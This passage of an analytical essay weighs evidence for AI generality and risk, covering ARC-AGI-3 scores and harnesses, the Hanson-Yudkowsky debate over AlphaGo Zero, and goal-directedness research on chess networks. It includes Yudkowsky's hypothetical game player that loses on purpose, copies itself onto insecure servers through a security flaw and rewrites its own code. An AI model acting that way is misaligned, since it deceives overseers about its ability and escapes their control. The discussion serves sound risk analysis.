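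Even that is probably too high for a system built for one game, since anyone who reads its design can see that it does nothing else. The record is nearly worthless for judging a general-purpose model that wins at something, because none of the seven was one. It also can't show whether the method behind a narrow winner, such as AlphaGo Zero's self-play, will later produce something broader. The record is most useful as a reason to be somewhat suspicious of claims that only a general intelligence could pass some newer test, since people confidently made the same claim about chess and were wrong.

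### Measuring breadth separately from strength

A total score doesn't show whether a system solves hard tasks of a few kinds or easier tasks of many kinds. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) separate capability from generality in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They sort tasks by difficulty and plot the share that a system solves at each level. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality depends on the curve's shape and is highest when a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

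Imagine 100 puzzles at ten levels of difficulty, with five number puzzles and five word puzzles at each level. Two invented systems each solve 50:

| Level | System A solves | System B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10 of 10 at each level | 5 of 10 at each level |
| 5 and 6 | 5 of 10 at each level | 5 of 10 at each level |
| 7 to 10 | none | 5 of 10 at each level |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

System A solves all the easy number and word puzzles but starts to fail as they get harder. System B solves every number puzzle, however hard, but no word puzzles.

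Write h for difficulty and ψ(h) for the share of puzzles solved at that difficulty, and let level 1 cover difficulties from 0 to 1, level 2 from 1 to 2, and so on. The measures are then

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Both systems have a capability of 5. For A, the first term under the root is 26, so the spread is √(26 − 25) = 1 and the generality is 1. For B, the first term is 50, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and the generality is 0.2. By this measure A is five times as general as B, although their totals are equal.

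Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality can diverge, since some very specialised individuals are highly capable. The results depend on which tasks go into the pool. If all 100 puzzles were chess problems, a good chess engine would score as extremely general. The results also depend on how one measures difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, so a ranking based on human difficulty can make a machine's results look erratic. Once a system solves the whole pool, the curve is flat at 100% and does not show where the system would begin to fail.

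### Skill that training can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence should not be measured by skill, because a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can give a system any level of skill at a task. The skill then reflects the developer's effort and the data, and may be very little evidence of how the system would handle something new. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million games of chess against itself during training, many times more than a person could play in a lifetime.

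Chollet's alternative is to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights, the formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator is large when the situations a system must handle differ greatly from those it has met. The denominator counts the relevant information the system started with and what it picked up while learning. A system therefore scores well if it becomes skilled in unfamiliar situations using little information. Two programs with the same chess rating could have very different scores, and a program that came with a complete table of correct moves would get almost no credit for playing them.

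Nobody can calculate Chollet's full formula, because its terms depend on the length of the shortest programs that would produce certain results, and there is no general method for finding those programs. Language models add a practical problem: they are trained on a large part of the internet, and outsiders usually don't know what else is in their training data. Applying the definition therefore requires tasks that the system is unlikely to have encountered in any form. Chollet's own attempt, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

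### Predicting performance on new tasks

A good measure of general ability should predict how a system will do on tasks that were not used to calculate it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as kinds of reasoning, specialist knowledge and awareness of one's own ignorance. A language model then rated about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

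This gives each of the 15 models in the study a profile instead of a single score. A broad system has high levels on most scales, while a specialised one has high levels on only a few. The ratings were better than methods based on the question text at predicting which questions a model would get right, with the largest advantage on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The scales also showed that some benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. For example, one set of civil service exam questions used to test logical reasoning also requires a good deal of specialist knowledge.

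That is better evidence of generality than any one benchmark score, because the prediction could have failed. But the questions were all short and text-based, with known answers. A model could score uniformly well on them and still be poor at exploring an unfamiliar situation and working out what to do.

### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this kind of exploration. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 as the successor to his grid puzzles. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a collection of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and then sees what has changed. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to learn this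 by experiment and use it on later, harder levels.

The designers tried to rule out help from prior knowledge. The games rely only on ideas that nearly all people share, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. To check that two games were different, the designers considered whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. If it could, the games were probably too alike. The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, deliberately making the private games harder and unlike the public ones.

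Scoring depends on the number of actions a player takes. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first attempt. An AI system that completes the level in a actions scores about

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that completed the first three at the human pace and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it had taken twice as many actions, it would score 10%.

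The squared ratio penalizes trial and error, and it is a practical version of one part of Chollet's definition. The number of actions measures how much experience of the game a system needed. It doesn't measure what the system knew before it started or how much computing it used, since thinking between moves doesn't count as an action.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that "Humans score 100%", which means that at least some people solved each game, though a typical person often fails. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers accepted it if at least two of them finished. OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

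### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The best general-purpose model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Eight months later several models scored close to 100%, but not all under the same test conditions. The tests differed in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act.

ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that model's scores under both harnesses. The other adapter scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the later Standard scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. All the scores are for private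 games.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

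The results page doesn't list the harness used for each score. Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1% must have come from the adapter, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows only the Standard harness and the adapter, and Faisal reports that the highest Standard score was Fable's 81.2%.

The news site TNW argued against the higher figure in an article headlined *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning, far above its best Standard result.

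The headline is overstated, though. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's earlier test of similar memory settings on the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under ARC Prize's harness, Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also lost the oldest moves once the record grew past a limit. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private games, so most of the gap between its score and Sol's must be due to the model.

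The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke University designed around them after seeing three of the public games. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. A person playing the games remembers their recent thinking, and a model in ordinary use retains its earlier reasoning if its developer turns these settings on. The adapter score therefore seems the better guide to what a deployed system can do. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, and it shows how much these models still depend on someone else to manage their memory.

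### Why these games reveal more than Go

A Go match tests a program only on a task it was prepared for. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model dozens of games that it has presumably never seen, each with its own rules, and one attempt at learning them. A program built only for Go could not play them. Superhuman performance at Go is therefore little evidence that a system is broad. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because a broad system is much more likely to achieve one than a narrow system.

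Astra was also efficient. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after those systems could finish the games.

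Astra's notes suggest how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, which control moved which part, and what sequence of changes it planned to make. In a separate test, where it could also write and run code, it played a maze game with guards and wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare those predictions with what happened. Building a model of unfamiliar rules and correcting it against observation is a much more widely useful ability than judging Go positions.

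A narrower explanation is that developers trained their models on large numbers of similar games. Chollet's definition would then discount much of the score, because the skill came from that training. The earlier grid puzzles give this explanation some support. ARC Prize gave puzzles written as numbers to a version of Gemini 3. The prompt didn't mention the benchmark or say which number stood for which colour, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that puzzles of this type were well represented in the model's training. Developers could also train a model on games by having it generate similar ones, solve them and learn from its solutions.

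ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its main leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Systems built for the benchmark can do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 contest, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and save what they learn in files. None of its training used the test games, so it had to learn them as it played. But people who knew the benchmark had chosen how it would learn, so its score is weaker evidence of breadth than the same score from a model that nobody had prepared.

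Special preparation probably doesn't explain all of the rise. The private games differ from the public ones by design, and the same models improved quickly at mathematics and programming over the same months. Preparation could still explain a substantial part, and nobody outside the companies can say how much.

### ARC Prize's own limits on the claim

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the AGI era. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, as TNW reports, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark, before any system had passed, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. So it did not downgrade the test after a machine passed it, as critics did with chess.

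Their reasons are that the same action in these games always has the same effect, every game has a fixed goal and an end, and all the games share one simple format. A manager who takes over a failing shop has none of these advantages. Customers react differently from day to day, nobody can be sure which changes helped, and there may be no agreed point at which the job is done. Even on other benchmarks, Astra's results were uneven, and it did worse than its predecessor on some.

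Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, accepts that Astra builds models of the games and calls this impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. A score of 99.9% doesn't measure that robustness because, in the terms of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the curve has reached the top of the chart and no longer shows where the model would start to fail.

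Each ARC-AGI-3 game also takes a person only a few minutes, while most human skills take much longer to acquire. Epoch AI, a research group, tests learning over a longer period by having models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games.

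Measuring efficiency in actions also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, and the Standard run cost about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

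## What AlphaGo Zero showed about the method behind it

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, could only play Go, but the way it had learned set off a well-known argument about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI could become powerful very quickly, and the economist Robin Hanson replied that it was hardly evidence at all. They were arguing about what its success implied for other systems people might build.

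### The disagreement since 2008

The two had debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011. The 2013 book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their arguments. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the economy. In a later summary of his view, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson says the world economy might go from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few months, after a transition of about a decade.

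Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether one AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a system able to improve its own design would get better at finding further improvements. Within weeks or even hours, it might be far more capable than anything else. They called this "foom". Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought many people would build on one another's inventions over decades, as gears led to the steam engine and then the railway.

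Yudkowsky's and Hanson's forecasts differed because they disagreed about what makes a system intelligent. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is "mostly about architecture", meaning the basic design of a mind, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. He guessed that about ten such insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, so a small team might find them and leap ahead. Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from content, a vast stock of particular knowledge, skills and small improvements. In his view, no small team could produce all of that itself, so it would have to trade with everyone else, and its gains would spread. He therefore treats research on economic growth, in *Foom Debate, Again*, as the best guide to how broadly capable systems grow.

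They also explained human success differently. Yudkowsky attributed much of it to people having a better mental architecture than chimpanzees. Hanson thought it was a one-time gain that came from language, which allowed people to accumulate culture. He argued that the rest of us would still outcompete a group of humans with improved brains if they were isolated in a forest.

### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

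Yudkowsky's essay, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published, starts from the fact that AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had first studied the play of human experts. AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version so far. People had spent centuries working out openings and tactics and teaching them to children, and DeepMind got better results by leaving all of it out. If ability came mainly from accumulated content, we would expect leaving it out to make the program weaker. Yudkowsky had said in the earlier debate that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and he thought the result supported him.

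The program was also simpler than its predecessors. They used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no hand-designed features. DeepMind seemed to need very few components developed by other companies, whereas Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him, expected a company applying AI to a new field to need many. Yudkowsky thought that if rivals couldn't copy the program, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill at using ideas that were already public.

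In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that their developers had largely stopped testing them against humans. People made this progress by improving and simplifying the design, without any system that improved itself. Yudkowsky's case for foom had rested mainly on self-improvement, so progress here was faster than his argument required. He admits that he lost money betting against such fast progress.

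He also grants that AlphaGo isn't a general AI and that humans have something it lacks. But if Hanson is right that even machines with this missing ingredient will progress slowly, one field at a time, and depend on a large market, then a machine without it should not have progressed so quickly and with so little help.

This last step, from Go to general AI, is the weakest in the argument. It assumes that a machine with more general abilities would progress at least as easily in other fields as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. But Go might be unusually easy for machines, for reasons unrelated to generality.

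Yudkowsky expected this objection. He agreed that Go is a closed system that a program can learn through self-play, but pointed out that humans still took centuries to learn to play it. Anyone who relied on the difference between Go and the world would have to assume three things:

- the world contains vital facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that thinks extremely fast;
- people have learned those facts over centuries of accumulating culture;
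- AI systems cannot quickly absorb what people have learned.

He called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought the world would end if it were false. He proposed writing it down and watching for evidence against it.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was impressive, but pointed out that computer scientists have spent decades finding simple, general tools that give superhuman results. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and in many fields linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts better than people do. Each tool is useful for many tasks, but all of them together had come nowhere near human-level general AI. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was, or contained, one more such tool. He expected people to find others and doubted that this was close to the last one needed for human-level general AI.

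Hanson argued from experience with software. Even programmers with many powerful tools solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. The design of a single tool can matter a great deal to that tool, but it matters much less to a large system than the mass of detail does. Hanson thought that progress towards human-level AI, averaged over all the tasks in an economy, had been slow, and that getting there at past rates might take centuries.

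Hanson said Yudkowsky could be right only if a few fairly obvious combinations of simple tools could do nearly every job once enough of those tools had been found. The first team to find the last tool could then gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. Hanson disagreed with this view but thought it would be hard to disprove.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were testing different pairs of hypotheses. Yudkowsky compared "good design produces ability quickly" with "ability depends on accumulated knowledge and parts from many suppliers", and AlphaGo Zero is much easier to explain under the first. Hanson compared "a few simple tools will be enough for general AI" with "general AI will need many tools in complicated combinations". A new tool is about equally likely to appear under either hypothesis, so he put the likelihood ratio close to 1. When a reader complained that he was treating the result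 as no evidence, Hanson answered that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and N + 1.

A commenter in the same discussion defended this with a comparison to terrorism. A big attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one is slight evidence that they are becoming less frequent. Big attacks happen occasionally even when the rate is constant, so the whole record may show no change in the rate.

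Another reader gave a good answer, which was that AlphaGo Zero did more than add a tool. Earlier game programs were complicated combinations of parts, and AlphaGo Zero played better with most of those parts removed. That is a small example of what Hanson said wouldn't happen on a large scale. It seems fair to count it as evidence for Yudkowsky, though only modest evidence because Go is one task.

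Hanson thought the complexity of the broadest capable systems would be more informative evidence. He thought the human brain was probably one complex example, and that general AI systems would eventually supply others. A broad system with a simple structure would therefore count against his view. Yudkowsky gave no equally clear test of his own view. But if success without human knowledge supports it, a general AI that needed a great deal of human knowledge must count against it.

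### Christiano's objection about earlier effort

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a written discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He argued that a jump in performance means little unless we know how much effort people had already put into the problem. Few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind, so a well-funded lab could make many of the gains at once. In a field where large companies already compete, someone has usually made the easy gains, and progress is steadier and more predictable.

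Christiano tried to measure the jump in stones, where one stone is roughly the difference in strength that a one-stone head start offsets. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012. About one of those stones came from greater computing power during play, so that version was roughly on trend.

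Christiano put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 rating points above the programs of 2012. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five. He discounted some of the gain because hardware had become faster and because self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences. He first estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule, but settled on about ten after working through the figures.

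The jump was therefore large even by Christiano's estimate, and his case depends on how he explains it. He agreed that if AI systems improved AI research the way AlphaZero improved at Go, the improvement would be extremely fast. He didn't expect that, because he thought companies would invest huge sums in automating research before any system became very good at it.

Yudkowsky suspected that people can always find a smooth trend in hindsight. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014. Yudkowsky also said he didn't recall AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to beat the professionals. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supports him on this, since it suggested that programs might need about another decade to beat the world champion, and they did it in two years.

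However, the surprise came earlier than Yudkowsky remembered. He recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol in March 2016, but a reader found that two public forecasting sites had put the chance at about 65%. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a more select group. By the time of the match, Fan Hui's defeat had been public for over a month, and many people had already changed their minds. Yudkowsky called AlphaGo Zero a milder shock than the first AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero therefore gave people less reason to bring forward their forecasts of general AI than the sequence of headlines might suggest.

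A harder problem for Christiano is deciding what counts as a neglected field. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers began, but many had worked on flight if balloons and airships count. A defender of the theory could always define the field after the event in whatever way fits the theory.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* avoids this problem by framing the dispute as whether the main gains will come from existing systems moving along their improvement curves or from new systems with much steeper curves. AlphaGo Zero is a good example of the second. Large language models are a more mixed case because the transformer was a new design, but much of the later progress came from training similar networks with more data and computing power.

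### How the predictions fared

When Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about AlphaGo Zero, no AI system was broad enough to test their views. The first to come close were large language models such as GPT-3. They got their breadth from learning to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned without human data.

In 2023, a LessWrong user went back through the 700 pages of the original debate and scored the predictions that events had tested:

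| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | no | yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or computer copies of human brains come first? | AI | brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | no | yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI system carry over to others? | mostly no | yes | Hanson |
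| Which matters more, algorithms or computing power? | algorithms | computing power, along with content | Hanson |
| Will AI need accumulated human knowledge? | not much | yes | unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | a few big ones | many small ones | unclear |

The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall. Several commenters disagreed with individual verdicts, and one concluded that if people still dispute who was right after the event, the predictions may have been too vague to score.

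AlphaGo Zero bears most directly on the question about human knowledge. The reviewer was cautious about that question, but one commenter would have decided it in Hanson's favor. The most useful systems in 2023 relied heavily on imitating people and mostly didn't produce new knowledge, with game-playing programs the exception. General-purpose models have since proved long-open mathematical conjectures, but they still begin their training by imitating people. AlphaGo Zero's independence from human knowledge didn't carry over easily even to other games. DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II started from human games, and OpenAI's system for Dota 2 relied on rewards that people had designed by hand.

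Yudkowsky was therefore wrong, at least so far, about the value of human knowledge, but he was much closer to the truth about whether needing it would hold AI back. Hanson had admired Cyc, whose staff entered facts one at a time, and he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Language models instead absorbed much of what people have written through a single general training process. Of the three parts of the "world-wrecking assumption", the claim that AI systems can't quickly absorb human knowledge has proved least accurate.

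The result of Hanson's own test, the complexity of broad systems, depends on what one counts. The code that defines a language model is short, and the network consists mostly of the same kind of layer repeated many times. One such network can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, although nobody designed a separate part for each task. Judged by its code, it is the simple, broad system that Hanson doubted anyone would build. But the trained network also has billions of parameters, which hold a great deal of detail learned from human text, and judged by those it looks more like the content he had in mind. Readers had already noticed this difficulty in the 2017 exchange, where one pointed out that a new AlphaGo network differs greatly from the same network after millions of games, even though their design is identical.

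The simplicity of AlphaGo Zero's design still seems to support Yudkowsky's position, because it determines how much work people have to do. Hanson expected people to build broad ability from many separate tools, and most of that work turned out to be unnecessary. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued such systems would be. The reviewer looked for a clear prediction of this in the debate and couldn't find one, so Yudkowsky deserves only partial credit.

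Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about computing power. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which fairly describes much of the following decade. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. One commenter defended him by arguing that sending the transformer design back to 2008 would have helped researchers more than sending modern chips, and another by noting that some good language models could already run on a laptop. But no one had trained those models on a laptop, and training uses most of the computing power. AlphaGo Zero also fits Hanson's account, since it replaced human games with a great deal of computation.

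No single laboratory has pulled far ahead either, the way DeepMind briefly did in Go. This favours Hanson but doesn't settle the original dispute, because Yudkowsky mainly predicted what would happen once AI could improve itself with little human help.

Developers eventually returned to AlphaGo Zero's way of learning. After training a model on text, they now have it attempt many problems, often in mathematics and programming, and use reinforcement learning to make successful approaches more likely. As in Go, the model learns from its own attempts, and this works best where a computer can easily check the result. But the order of training is closer to that of the original AlphaGo, which learned from human experts before it played against itself. DeepMind found that it could drop the human stage for Go. A general model trained successfully without human text would be far stronger evidence for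 Yudkowsky's view than AlphaGo Zero was.

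## Goal-directedness: whether a system that wins wants to win

The third step in the argument from a score to a takeover infers goal-directedness from high capability. Game programs seem to support this step. AlphaGo Zero kept winning whatever its opponents did, so people naturally describe it as trying to win. But we can't use that description to predict how the program would act outside the game until we define "trying". Researchers define it in two main ways.

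Goal-directedness can be defined in two ways. Under the behavioural definition, a system is goal-directed if it keeps reaching the same outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles. Under the mechanistic definition, it must have an internal process that represents possible outcomes, compares them and picks actions based on where they lead.

A system can satisfy either definition without the other. Chess programmers have computed tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program that looks up its moves in them will win from every winning position against any defence, without considering any future moves. Conversely, a system that plans with a badly mistaken model of the world compares outcomes but seldom reaches the one it rates highest.

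### A thermostat, a blender, a chess engine and a language model

| System | Does it reach the same outcome despite obstacles? | Does it search over outcomes internally? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes, against changes in the weather | no |
| Blender | no | no |
| Chess engine with tree search | yes, against any legal play | yes, over board positions |
| Language model answering one question | hardly | possibly, to some degree |
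| Language model with tools and an assigned task | often | partly, and sometimes in written plans |

A thermostat keeps a room near its set temperature through cold nights and open windows by comparing one reading with one setting. It does nothing to stop its battery from running down. So it passes the behavioural test only against a very short list of obstacles.

In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023), a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky gives the example of a blender. It may be very good at blending apples without having the goal of blending apples, and how smoothly it blends has no bearing on whether it has that goal. Yudkowsky would think differently about a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into wherever the owner kept the apples and blended those, and did this in several houses. It would reach much the same outcome from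 different starting points, which is very improbable unless something is steering toward that outcome.

A chess engine passes both tests as long as the game lasts. Its opponent creates obstacles, and the engine finds a way around them by comparing the positions its moves could lead to. If someone rearranges the pieces between moves, it just calculates the best move in the new position.

Language models are harder to classify. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, very probably did not search possible courses of events for one that led to an outcome it preferred, though he added that nobody knew what was going on inside it. When Alexander suggested that the model had the goal of imitating text, Yudkowsky answered that the training process was somewhat goal-directed and that the model was its product. Similarly, an exhaustive search produced the chess tables, but a program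 that reads them does not search. A current model with tools and a task is closer to the modified blender, because it often tries another route when the first one fails.

### AlphaGo steers hard, but only on the board

Yudkowsky calls a system "consequentialist" if it selects actions for their consequences. (This is separate from the ethical theory of that name.) In the conversation with Alexander, he said that programs like AlphaGo are more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because they rely so heavily on tree search. A program that matched AlphaGo by brute-force search on an enormous computer would be even more purely consequentialist, since it wouldn't use a network's trained guesses.

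Yet he also described AlphaGo as "relatively narrowly consequentialist". Its weakness lies in what it steers, which is a Go board and nothing else. Yudkowsky gave three examples of a Go player that would be more frightening:

- It loses some games on purpose, without any training to do so, because people who think they have a chance will play more often and it can then win more games in total.
- It uses a security flaw to copy itself onto poorly defended servers, again without such training, so that it can play and win more games.
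- It rewrites parts of its own code and tests whether the new version wins more.

None of these players needs to be better at Go than AlphaGo. The one that loses on purpose would have a worse record, so someone who judged danger by results would wrongly consider it the less dangerous of the two.

All three act on something outside the current game, and at least the first two also aim to increase the total number of wins. AlphaZero's training does not reward either, because it treats each game separately and nothing the network outputs can bring about another game.

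A long winning record against varied opponents is therefore strong evidence that a program steers within the game, because it would be very hard to win so reliably any other way, apart from something like the lookup tables. It is almost no evidence that the program steers anything else. High scores on exam-style benchmarks are weaker evidence even within their own field, because a fixed list of questions doesn't counter the program's answers the way an opponent counters its moves.

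### Look-ahead that a network learned for itself

AlphaZero looks ahead because programmers wrote a search for it. Language models have no built-in search, so it matters whether training a network to give good answers can also teach it to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Leela Chess Zero, studying only the network that suggests moves. Without search, this network still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

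The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player makes a follow-up move. They wanted to know whether the network already represents the follow-up when it picks the first move.

Their main method was to replace part of the network's internal activity. They altered a puzzle slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the network chose a different move. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle but copied in the activity for one square from the altered version. If this changed the network's choice, the choice must have depended on information in that square's activity.

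Two-thirds of the way through the network, swapping the activity at the square where the follow-up move would land reduced the correct move's probability, on average, by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Swapping the activity at the most influential unrelated square reduced it by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a connection that often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the strength of this connection to zero, a change to one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, did damage equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. They then trained a simple program to read the follow-up move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of program applied to a network with random parameters.

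Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network compares several lines of play, as a real search would, which Jenner and colleagues had not shown. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other. Cruz also traced look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though the signal at that distance was faint. The results varied greatly with the type of position, so the network doesn't seem to apply one procedure everywhere.

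Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later worked out which move the same network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, many of them forced checkmates, it would have played the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move. The signs of look-ahead were still present, and in 97% of these cases the network forecast a better result after the winning move than after the move it chose.

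In the puzzles the network got wrong, the winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they shifted the network's activity to put less weight on countering the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

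Leela's networks are trained to match the results of a search, and on these puzzles 93% of the search goes to the winning move, so the training doesn't directly explain the mistake. The most likely explanation is that favoring cautious moves works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. With enough search, the full engine finds the winning moves anyway.

These studies are evidence for hypothesis (b), that methods of this kind can lead to general agents, because they show that ordinary training can produce some of the mechanisms for planning without anyone designing them. This evidence is limited because chess rewards looking ahead more than most tasks do, and because in the network that Sandmann and colleagues examined, the mechanism for finding a win sometimes ran correctly without controlling what the network did.

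### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in 2023 that skill at long-horizon tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, goes together with goal-directedness. AI systems were then poor at such tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything, and Soares thought these were more or less the same fact.

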